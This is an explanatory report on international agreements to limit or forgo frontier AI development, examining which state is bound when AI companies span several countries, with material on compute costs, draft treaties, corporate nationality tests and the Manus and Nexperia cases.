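# Multinational AI companies and the question of which state is bound by a promise to forgo frontier AI

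## How frontier models are made, and which states can give orders to the makers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can write prose and code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer for a user. Some researchers have proposed that states agree to limit or forgo the development of such models. Under an agreement to forgo it, each state would promise that nobody within the reach of its promise develops frontier AI. States would sign the agreement, but companies build the models, and a company can register in one country, have a parent company in another, employ engineers in several more and rent computers elsewhere. Which state's promise covers a company's work depends partly on which step in making a model is in question.

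### From experiments to a finished model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training software sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model makes fewer mistakes on a huge number of examples. The computing power this takes is called compute, and engineers measure it in operations (FLOP) or in chips.

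Research comes first and takes most of the compute budget. Before a company commits to a big training run, its staff test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that never reach the public. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies whose spending totals come from the documents they published when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by working out how many chip-hours each model's operations would need and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The estimates are uncertain (one MiniMax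 video model may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million) and cover only three companies. Spending also overstates research's share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

If the pattern holds, a limit on frontier AI will be harder to draft. Most proposals identify frontier AI by the compute used to train a model, so a country could host much of a company's research without ever hosting a training run that exceeds the threshold.

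Next, workers collect, clean and label text, images and other material, sometimes under contracts that cross borders. Then the developer starts pre-training, the step that needs the most hardware. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Some developers use their own chips, while others rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centers and sells the use of the machines.

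Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, and estimated that the data center for such a training run would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. He treated 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny. His case for regulating by compute depends on these runs staying large, expensive and easy to see.

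Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. They train it further on selected examples, reward it for good outputs, and test it, repeating the process until they are satisfied with the results. Post-training takes a moderate amount of compute and a lot of skilled labor. It can happen in a different building from pre-training, and sometimes a different company does it.

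Training leaves the developer with a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Storing the weights costs very little compared with producing them, but securing them is expensive. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which a company could probably stop criminal hackers and disloyal insiders. Some developers publish their weights, after which nobody can recall them.

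Deployment means putting the model to use, inside the company or through a website or programming interface that customers pay for. Every answer uses compute, so a model needs chips for as long as people use it. Developers also keep training a model after release, using corrections and new material, and its capability can grow over successive rounds without another full pre-training run. Drafters of a promise not to "develop" frontier AI would have to decide whether such updates count.

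Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave a rare account of its costs when it filed papers for a sale of shares in October 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year. Of this, $2.38 billion went to serving customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. The revenue and operating loss reported in CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) imply total costs of about $17 billion for the half-year, so compute made up a little over half. Compute was a similar or larger share of costs at the two Chinese companies in 2025, roughly 57 percent at MiniMax and 62 percent at Z.ai, according to figures that the research institute Epoch AI drew from their listing documents. Staff made up about 15 percent of costs at MiniMax and about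 23 percent at Z.ai.

Most of the money goes to chips, which stay where they are installed. People cost less and move more easily. They may also become less of a constraint. Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That figure comes from the company's own prospectus, which is meant to attract investors, and it measures code rather than research judgment.

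### Companies build the models, states sign the treaties

A handful of companies and research labs make the most powerful AI systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI estimates that five of them led in compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. These companies are private in the sense that no government owns them, although anyone can buy shares in Google's parent or in Meta.

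Even a company that looks simple on paper operates from several places. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation and a San Francisco street address as its principal executive office. Mint reports that the San Francisco address is a mail drop. The computing happens elsewhere, much of it in other companies' data centers. CNA reports that Anthropic's cloud contracts for the next seven to ten years come to about $114.5 billion at Google, at least $110 billion at Amazon and $44.9 billion at Microsoft. Amazon and Google are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders.

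None of these companies can join a treaty between states. If the United States promised other governments that nobody would train a model above some limit, the promise would bind the United States, and Anthropic would have no obligation to those governments under it. In some legal systems a treaty can become domestic law without further legislation, but a limit on training runs would still need a regulator, reporting duties and penalties, which a legislature or ministry has to create.

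Belfield's proposal has two layers. At the national level, companies would notify their government before a frontier training run and submit an assessment of its risks, data centers would report how customers use their chips, and the government could stop a run that broke the rules. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems. He models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise defines verification as any process by which member states assess each other's compliance. A complaint about a company's training run would therefore go to a government, and the agreement has to make clear which one.

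Belfield asks how a government can make sure of systems "trained within its territory, or by companies headquartered in its territory". If a company has its head office in one country and trains its models at a data center in another, both governments fit that description.

### Territory, nationality and control

Jurisdiction is a state's right to make and enforce rules for people, places or conduct. Its most familiar basis is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens within its borders. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), drawing on a standard restatement of American foreign-relations law, adds that the same principle lets a state regulate conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects at home. For a frontier model, territory gives jurisdiction first to the state that contains the data center, with its building, chips and power supply, and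 also to any state with an office where staff design the training run.

A state may make rules for its own citizens and companies on the basis of their nationality, even when they act abroad. According to the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), states once limited their jurisdiction mainly to persons, property and acts on their own territory, plus relatively exceptional cases of nationals traveling abroad. The same text lists the growing number of multinational corporations among the reasons why states now extend their jurisdiction further. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data at the government's request, wherever in the world they store it. A state can regulate a training run through the nationality of the company that trains the model or of the cloud provider that runs the machines.

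Control means actual power over a place, a company or an activity, with or without legal title. It describes what a state can make happen, whereas the other two links give the state a reason to claim a right. An army that occupies a province controls it without owning it. A government that can pressure a cloud provider to shut off a customer's machines has some control over that customer's training run, even if the customer is foreign and the machines are abroad. Arms-control treaties often use the phrase "jurisdiction or control" so that lacking legal title does not free a state from a duty.

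States' jurisdictions often overlap. Richardson and colleagues list three governments that may claim jurisdiction over the same data center: those of the country where it is located, the country where its operator is headquartered, and the country whose residents' data it holds.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

A government can have a valid legal claim over a data center without actually controlling it. According to Richardson and colleagues, control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

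A frontier lab might register a company in a small country because taxes there are low. If that country joined an agreement to forgo frontier AI, its parliament could forbid the company to train a model above the limit, because the company is its national. The company could still train the model in a data center on another continent, which the small country's inspectors may not enter without the consent of the government there. That government may have joined no agreement and may want the tax revenue. A court in the small country could fine the company, but could not enforce the fine if the company kept no money, staff or equipment there. The government could strike the company off the register, but its owners could then form a new company elsewhere and continue the training run without interruption.

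The country on the other continent could send police to the data center and cut the power, but the company is breaking none of its rules.

Most real cases fall in between. A government with few inspectors abroad may still have leverage over a company whose directors, bank accounts or customers are in its territory. Belfield proposes another kind of leverage, which is to let companies amass large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. This works only for governments that can influence who gets the chips.

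### A company spread over five states

An AI developer can have links to several states at once. Suppose a company incorporated in state A has a parent headquartered in state B. It trains a model above an agreed limit in a data center in state C, operated by a cloud provider from state D. Its staff work in A, B and E.

| State | Connection to the training run | Possible link | Within the state's physical reach |
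|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company's registration; some staff | Nationality of the company; territory | Company register, an office, employees |
| B | The parent's headquarters; some staff | Nationality of the parent; territory; perhaps control through the parent | Directors, an office, employees |
| C | The data center | Territory | Building, chips, power supply |
| D | The cloud provider | Nationality of the provider; perhaps control through it | The provider's management |
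| E | Some staff | Territory | Employees and their equipment |

Each of the five states has a connection to the training run, but none contains all of it. State C has the chips but may have nobody who understands the model. State E may have the people who designed the training method, though no part of the run takes place there. States A and B each have some claim to be the company's home, and it is not obvious which claim is better or whether both states could owe the same duty at once.

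The case does not specify how many of the five states have joined the agreement. If only B has joined, the question is whether the acts of a subsidiary abroad break B's promise. If all five have joined, each may claim that another is responsible.

The case also simplifies the engineering by putting the whole run in one data center. Developers can already divide training among several, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that spreading a large run over many sites will reduce efficiency only slightly. Three or four states could then take the place of State C, each hosting a share of the computation that is below the limit.

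## What a state gives up when it forgoes frontier AI

The losses a state would face by forgoing frontier AI depend on what it promises to forbid. Governments could make at least five different promises, and they could sign one without the others.

### Five things a state could promise

If a state promises that nobody will carry out a frontier training run on its territory, the people who would have built, powered and run the data center lose that income, and the government loses the tax on it. The government also loses leverage, because it could have cut the power to chips inside its borders. A country without large data centers gives up only the chance to attract one, and its companies can still train models abroad.

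The countries where the leading AI companies have their headquarters, above all the United States and China, would give up the most by promising that their companies will not train frontier models anywhere. Those companies would lose their next products, and their governments would lose tax on the profits and a domestic supplier for military and intelligence work. A country that is home to no such company would give up almost nothing by making this promise, unless it had to count a foreign company's local subsidiary as its own.

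Some governments might want to keep domestic development and refuse only to host training runs for foreigners. If a state has already banned all large runs on its territory, refusing to host has an additional effect only when a developer splits a run among several countries and keeps each share below the limit. When a state refuses to host, its data center operators lose customers, and it loses influence over the foreign developers whose machines it houses.

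A state could also forbid its citizens to work on frontier training runs, wherever they live. Researchers would bear most of the burden, since some would have to choose between their job and their country's law. Few people do this work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. A country with many researchers abroad could give up a lot of influence this way, even if it had no labs at home.

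The broadest promise is that nobody in the country will possess or use the weights of a frontier model. It would affect hospitals, software companies, ministries and armed forces that never trained a model. If a state bans only possession, its residents can still use a model that runs abroad, but they depend on the foreign supplier for access. If it also bans use, they lose access to frontier models altogether, and the state's cyber defenders may face attackers who can still use one.

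### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, who published full treaty articles with commentary. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop developers from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely.

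Under Article IV, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. That limit is a twentieth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Further training of models that existed before the agreement could use at most 10²³ operations. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company could not avoid the limits by calling its work an update.

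A state that joined would therefore give up much more than the most advanced models of the day. It would keep the use of existing models, which companies could still run in privately owned data centers under monitoring. Specialized research, such as drug discovery, could also continue.

Several articles bear on the question of whose companies a state must restrain:

- Article I obliges each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions".
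- Article IV bars a party from permitting "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits.
- Article V requires each party to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s in its jurisdiction into facilities open to inspection.
- Article VIII requires each party to prevent prohibited research, which includes work on better training methods for general-purpose models, by any entity in its jurisdiction.
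- Article X gives the country where a suspected site stands 24 hours to admit inspectors.

The scope of the promise depends mainly on the word "jurisdiction", which is not among the twenty terms that Scher and colleagues define in Article II. They pair it with "borders" in Article I, which suggests that it extends beyond territory, presumably to a state's companies abroad. In Article V it can hardly mean more than territory, because a government cannot relocate chips in another country.

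Suppose a company has its parent in one state and trains a model through a subsidiary in another. If both states have joined, the agreement covers the training, since each state has some jurisdiction over it and neither may permit it. If only the parent state has joined, the agreement covers the training only if a subsidiary registered abroad counts as an entity within that state's jurisdiction, and the draft leaves that open. Article VI would make such training harder, because parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. Those states could still rent chips in member countries, where monitors would check for forbidden training.

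Scher and colleagues address one multinational case directly. In a note to Article VIII, they describe a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. They intend each of the three states to be responsible for stopping the part within its reach. The article therefore forbids parties to assist prohibited research by, among other things, funding, hosting, supervising or teaching it. Read strictly, this ban restrains governments but not the companies under them, so the result described in the note also depends on the separate duty to prevent research by private entities. The draft nearly settles the multinational case for research but leaves more doubt about training runs, for which Article IV contains no similar list.

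### Thresholds, chips and exit in other proposals

The ceiling in that draft is in the middle of the range that others have proposed. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ operations, in a treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. Domestic rules have tended to set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes special risk above 10²⁵, and an executive order under President Biden required reports above 10²⁶.

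Some proposals would move frontier development instead of ending it. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵. A state that joined would give up private development above the lower limit and gain a share in the joint laboratory.

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would let companies train above its threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. A state would keep its industry as long as the audits went well, but it could no longer let a company proceed against the auditors' judgment. The company's home state would matter less because the pause would apply to a model wherever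 it came from. Some government would still have to make the company admit the auditors, and the paper's abstract does not say which one would do so for a company with several home states.

Belfield's "NPT for AI" is named after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. Under Belfield's proposal, a state could import advanced chips only if it regulated frontier AI to a standard that an international agency had certified. A state that agreed could keep its developers but would have to submit them to supervision. His wording covers both the state where a company has its headquarters and the state where its data center is located, so two states could have a duty to regulate the same training run. The threat to withhold chips would mainly put pressure on the state with the data center,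 because a company's home government would need few chips if the company did all its training abroad.

How much a state gives up also depends on how long the agreement lasts. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) borrows the compute ceiling from Scher and colleagues and assumes that NATO's members and China sign. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

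Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters. A state that left Finke's agreement could return to frontier development fairly quickly, while one that left Scher and colleagues' agreement would have to start again without those clusters.

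Finke does not discuss which signatory is responsible for a multinational company. But a company from a signatory state might build a data center in a state outside the agreement and so give that state enough chips to catch up, which is the emergency the withdrawal clause exists for.

### The White House accord, a promise by companies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

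The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They did not agree to any limit on compute. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The United States gave up nothing under the accord, and foreign governments gained no right to complain.

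It is unclear whether the accord covers the companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprinted long passages that refer to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" and to each company's controls on "its models", without limiting them by location or mentioning subsidiaries. The natural reading is that a model trained by a foreign subsidiary still belongs to the company, and the parent's management could order the subsidiary to apply the controls. But no regulator would have the power to correct a company that preferred a narrower reading.

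In one respect, companies can promise to forgo frontier AI more easily than states can. A parent company can give its offices in ten countries the same instruction on the same day, and it can withdraw the instruction just as quickly.

### Does a host state give up little?

A government whose country hosts a foreign-owned lab might conclude that it can forgo frontier AI cheaply. Britain, where the American company Google has its DeepMind laboratory, is an obvious candidate. The argument would go like this:

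1. The foreign parent owns the models, so the host has no frontier AI of its own to lose.
2. The largest training runs happen in other countries, so a ban would stop nothing at home.
3. Residents can go on using models that companies make elsewhere.
4. The lab employs too few people to matter much to the economy.
5. If circumstances change, the host can leave the agreement and start building.

The parent company's ownership matters most if the weights are on servers abroad. In an emergency, the host government could not run a model whose weights it had never held. But it has authority over the lab's local office and staff, so it can question them, set safety rules for their work and attach conditions to public support. It loses that leverage if the lab moves its frontier work abroad.

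If a host state has no large data center, a promise that covers only large training runs on its territory would stop nothing at home. Extending the promise to research, which took far more of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024 than final training runs did, would stop work there. Under Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, the host would have to stop staff from improving the training of general-purpose models.

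Access to models from elsewhere depends on who else signs. If the host forgoes frontier AI alone, foreign companies will keep improving their models, and its residents can buy access as long as the supplier and the supplier's government allow it. If the United States and China forgo it as well, there will be no new frontier models to buy, so the host's residents would miss the benefits whether or not the host signed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state outside the agreement also could not normally buy AI chips. If both countries sign, the host may therefore give up little by signing too.

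A state that forgoes frontier AI gives up few jobs. If the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff worldwide, one country's share is tiny next to its workforce, and a research office without a data center brings the host little beyond salaries, the taxes on them and some local spending. This is the strongest argument that the state gives up little national income. It could still give up much of its ability to build frontier AI, because a few hundred people could be a large share of everyone who knows how.

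Leaving the agreement and starting to build is the least plausible step for a host. Finke's four months is enough time to build a data center, but the host would also need people who can train a frontier model. If the only people there who could do so worked for a foreign company, that company may have moved them to other countries or other projects years earlier. The United States would have its own companies to turn to.

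If only the host state forgoes frontier AI, the company could transfer its researchers to its home country, where they would continue the same work. The host would then have given up the lab without reducing the amount of frontier AI in the world.

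## Which country a company belongs to

A state that promises to keep its companies out of frontier AI needs a way to tell which companies are its own. Governments and courts use four main tests of a company's nationality:

- Under the incorporation test, a company belongs to the state where its founders registered it.
- Under the seat-of-management test, it belongs to the state where its senior executives run the business.
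- Under the ownership or control test, it belongs to the state whose citizens or companies hold most of its shares, or can direct it in some other way.
- Under the ultimate-parent test, officials follow the chain of shareholders up to the company at the top and take the state where that company has its headquarters. Some American export rules for chips work this way.

Incorporation is the easiest test of a company's nationality to apply, because anyone can look the company up in a register. Finding out who controls it can take investigators months, since the shares may belong to holding companies in several countries.

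### Why a subsidiary is a separate company

Registration makes a company a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, owe money and go to court in its own name. A parent company that registers a subsidiary abroad creates a second legal person under the other state's law. The parent owns the subsidiary's shares, so it normally picks the directors and collects the dividends. It does not own the subsidiary's buildings or computers, and the subsidiary's creditors generally cannot make the parent pay.

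Suppose an American lab wants to train a model in Norway. If it opens a branch there, the branch is part of the American company, so the lab's nationality covers the work directly. If it registers a Norwegian subsidiary to rent the chips, the subsidiary is a Norwegian company under the incorporation test, even if every decision comes from California. The United States could still order the parent to use its votes to stop the training run, but the subsidiary's directors would also have to obey Norwegian law, which might require something else.

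### Barcelona Traction and Article 9

The leading decision on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company* (1970). The company was registered and had its head office in Canada, but it operated in Spain. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its property was then sold. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of shareholders it described as Belgian.

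The judges rejected the claim by 15 votes to 1. Spain had acted against the company, and the Belgians only held shares in it, so the right to complain belonged to the company's own state, Canada, which did not bring a case. Briggs, in *Barcelona Traction*, reads the decision as holding that no general rule lets a state protect its nationals' shareholdings in a foreign company.

The International Court of Justice reasoned that states create companies through their domestic law. Where international law has no rules about companies and shareholders, judges therefore have to look to domestic law, which treats a company and its shareholders as separate persons. The judges also saw practical difficulties in giving several states the same right.

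The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts rules for states, took up the question again in the 2000s. It adopted the International Law Commission's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006) on May 30 of that year. Diplomatic protection is a state's claim against another state for wrongfully injuring one of its nationals. Article 9 starts from the rule in Barcelona Traction, that a company has the nationality of the state under whose law its founders incorporated it. The International Law Commission then added an exception, under which a different state counts as the company's state if all of these conditions hold:

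1. Nationals of another state or states control the company.
2. The company has no substantial business in the state of incorporation.
3. Its seat of management is in another state.
4. Its financial control is in that same other state.

Under the exception, a lab run and financed from state B would still be B's company if it re-registered in state A and kept only a mailbox there. But the lab could avoid the exception by opening a real office in A, with enough engineers to count as substantial business. It could also move its financial control to a third state, because the exception applies only when management and financial control are in the same state.

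A frontier AI agreement could not simply adopt these rules, because they determine which state may complain when someone harms a company, and the agreement has to determine which state must answer for what the company does. Neither the judgment nor Article 9 establishes that a state with the right to protect a company also has a duty to restrain it. The judges applied general rules because Belgium and Spain had no treaty on the subject, so states that sign a treaty can write their own definition of a company's nationality.

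States that agree to forgo frontier AI may want a nationality rule that can assign a company to more than one state, because having two states forbid the same training run is a safeguard. Two states claiming compensation for the same injury, however, is a nuisance. The International Law Commission did not want to contemplate dual nationality for companies when it drafted Article 9 of its articles on diplomatic protection. In the Commission's debate, one member called this an error, because companies often form in one state and have their registered office in another. For individuals, the same draft accepts dual nationality and lets both states bring a claim together.

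### Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that can browse the internet, write reports and do other tasks without step-by-step instructions. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), the start-up became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025, a few months after Manus launched, and laid off staff in China. On December 29, Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

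Founders and investors called moving a Chinese company to Singapore "Singapore-washing". They hoped it would keep both governments at a distance, since the United States has blocked American investors from directly backing Chinese AI companies and China has tried to stop founders from moving their businesses offshore (Small 2026, *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*).

Meta's purchase of Manus ran into trouble after ten days. *Beijing's long arm hangs over Meta-Manus deal*, in The Straits Times, reported that Chinese officials were reviewing whether the deal had broken China's export control laws. On April 27, 2026, China's economic planning agency banned foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to cancel the sale. Beijing feared that promising Chinese AI companies would leave and take technology and talent to the United States, according to Lim (2026), in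 *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*.

Meta had maintained that the deal complied fully with the law, but it gave way. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). Early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). On August 11, Manus told its users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some of the data they had generated since the sale, because it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after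 China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

After the sale, Manus was not Chinese under any of the four tests. It was a Singapore company with its headquarters in Singapore, an American owner and an American ultimate parent. Beijing relied instead on the Chinese origin of the technology. Chinese police could not enter an office in Singapore, but some of the early investors were Chinese, and founders who built a company in China probably have reasons not to defy its government.

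The Manus case is weaker evidence that a state can call a company back. Manus moved to Singapore without apparent incident, and Beijing intervened only when an American company bought it. If Manus had stayed independent in Singapore, China might have done nothing.

### Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner

Nexperia makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is headquartered in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and was once part of the Dutch company Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought it in the late 2010s and owns it through a holding company in Hong Kong.

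On September 30, 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European enterprise, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, the order also barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff, according to a client note by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The government accused the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, technology and product assets to a foreign entity. Wingtech's lawyers portrayed Zhang as a businessman steering the company through geopolitical trouble.

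Besides the minister, members of Nexperia's own board intervened by going to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the judges suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to a trustee. The government denied any part in the case.

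China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers including Honda had to halt some production. Beijing lifted the ban after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, 2025. The judges' measures remained in force. In February 2026 the judges ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended, as The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported.

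By mid-November 2026, Dutch and Chinese courts were giving conflicting orders. On November 2, a court in the Chinese city of Dongguan barred several Nexperia entities and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) puts the fine for disobedience at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day. On November 11, the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to use the Dongguan ruling to obstruct Nexperia, and to withdraw two of its claims in China. Wingtech put the total possible fines at up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in the Chinese state newspaper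 Global Times.

In practice, Nexperia has already split. The court-appointed officials said in a public statement reported by Evertiq that Wingtech now controls Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from the Dongguan plant, and the Chinese arm has since rebuilt its own supply chain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech accuses the officials of proposing a formal split that would leave it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide the business, although they are sounding out new investors.

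Each state kept the part of Nexperia within its reach. An AI company could split in the same way. Unlike a chip plant, a model's weights can be copied, so both halves could end up with the same model. If one half were in a state outside the agreement, it could go on training.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Private companies also have to decide which country their customers belong to. Anthropic had already barred use of its models in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. That includes organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported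 regions.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the policy. A subsidiary abroad would find it hard to refuse demands from the Chinese authorities for its data or its help with intelligence work. Companies could also use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique known as distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* described the policy as the first of its kind by a major American AI company. The announcement was still on Anthropic's website in 2026.

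The rule combines the ownership test with the ultimate-parent test, and indirect ownership makes its 50 percent threshold harder to apply. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company 36 percent of the German firm, which is below the threshold. Yet it can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can outvote everyone else at the German firm. Anthropic's wider wording about control appears to cover this case, but someone still has to discover the chain of ownership.

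Nexperia would be hard to classify under Anthropic's ownership rule for customers. On a plain reading, Anthropic would refuse it because its owner, Wingtech, is Chinese. But Wingtech cannot vote most of its Nexperia shares, and officials appointed by a Dutch court are overseeing the company. A government applying the same rule to a frontier lab would have to decide whether ownership without votes still counts.

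Anthropic can use any test it likes because choosing whom to sell to requires no jurisdiction over the companies it turns away. A state can refuse to sell chips in much the same way. But to forbid a foreign company's training run, the state needs a legal claim over the company.

### How quickly each answer can change

The tests disagree about Manus and Nexperia, and a company can change its nationality under some of them much faster than under others.

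| Test | Manus under Meta | Nexperia | How a company can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Singapore | Netherlands | Register a new company and move the business into it |
| Seat of management | Singapore | Netherlands | Relocate the senior executives |
| Ownership or control | United States | China by ownership; a Dutch court's trustee holds nearly all the shares | Sell a majority of the shares |
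| Ultimate parent | United States | China | Sell to another group, or move the parent's headquarters |

Registering a new company can take days. Moving contracts, patents and staff into it takes longer, but Manus moved within a few months of its launch. A handful of executives can relocate as quickly. Selling a majority stake requires a buyer and often approval from regulators, and Manus needed about three and a half months after Beijing's order to announce its return to independence. For a large listed company, moving the parent is the slowest change, because shareholders must agree and the tax bill can be large.

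Governments can also change which country a company belongs to. The Enterprise Chamber, a Dutch court, took control of Nexperia away from its Chinese owner, while the company's registration and headquarters did not change.

An agreement that relied on incorporation alone would be easy to police but also easy to evade. The ultimate-parent test is harder to evade, but it can miss a company that foreign shareholders control even though none of them owns a majority. Drafters could avoid choosing by covering a company if any of the four tests links it to a member state. More companies would then have two or three responsible states, and the agreement would have to settle which of them acts first.

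### Can a company escape by moving?

A common objection to limits on AI is that companies will move to countries without them, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and companies will have to weigh it against the risks of fragmented rules, and that like-minded countries may respond by forming clubs with harmonized rules. A company that wanted to avoid those rules would then look for a country outside the club.

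An American AI company that moved its legal home abroad would still depend on the United States for most of what it needs to train a frontier model, especially chips. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has 54 percent of the world's computing capacity. In their sample of 775 data center projects elsewhere, American companies operated 48 percent by investment value. If those shares held generally, about three quarters of the world's capacity would be at least partly subject to American law. This figure is rough because the sample includes planned projects and measures investment rather than computing power. Still, a lab that gave up its American registration would probably keep renting machines from American companies.

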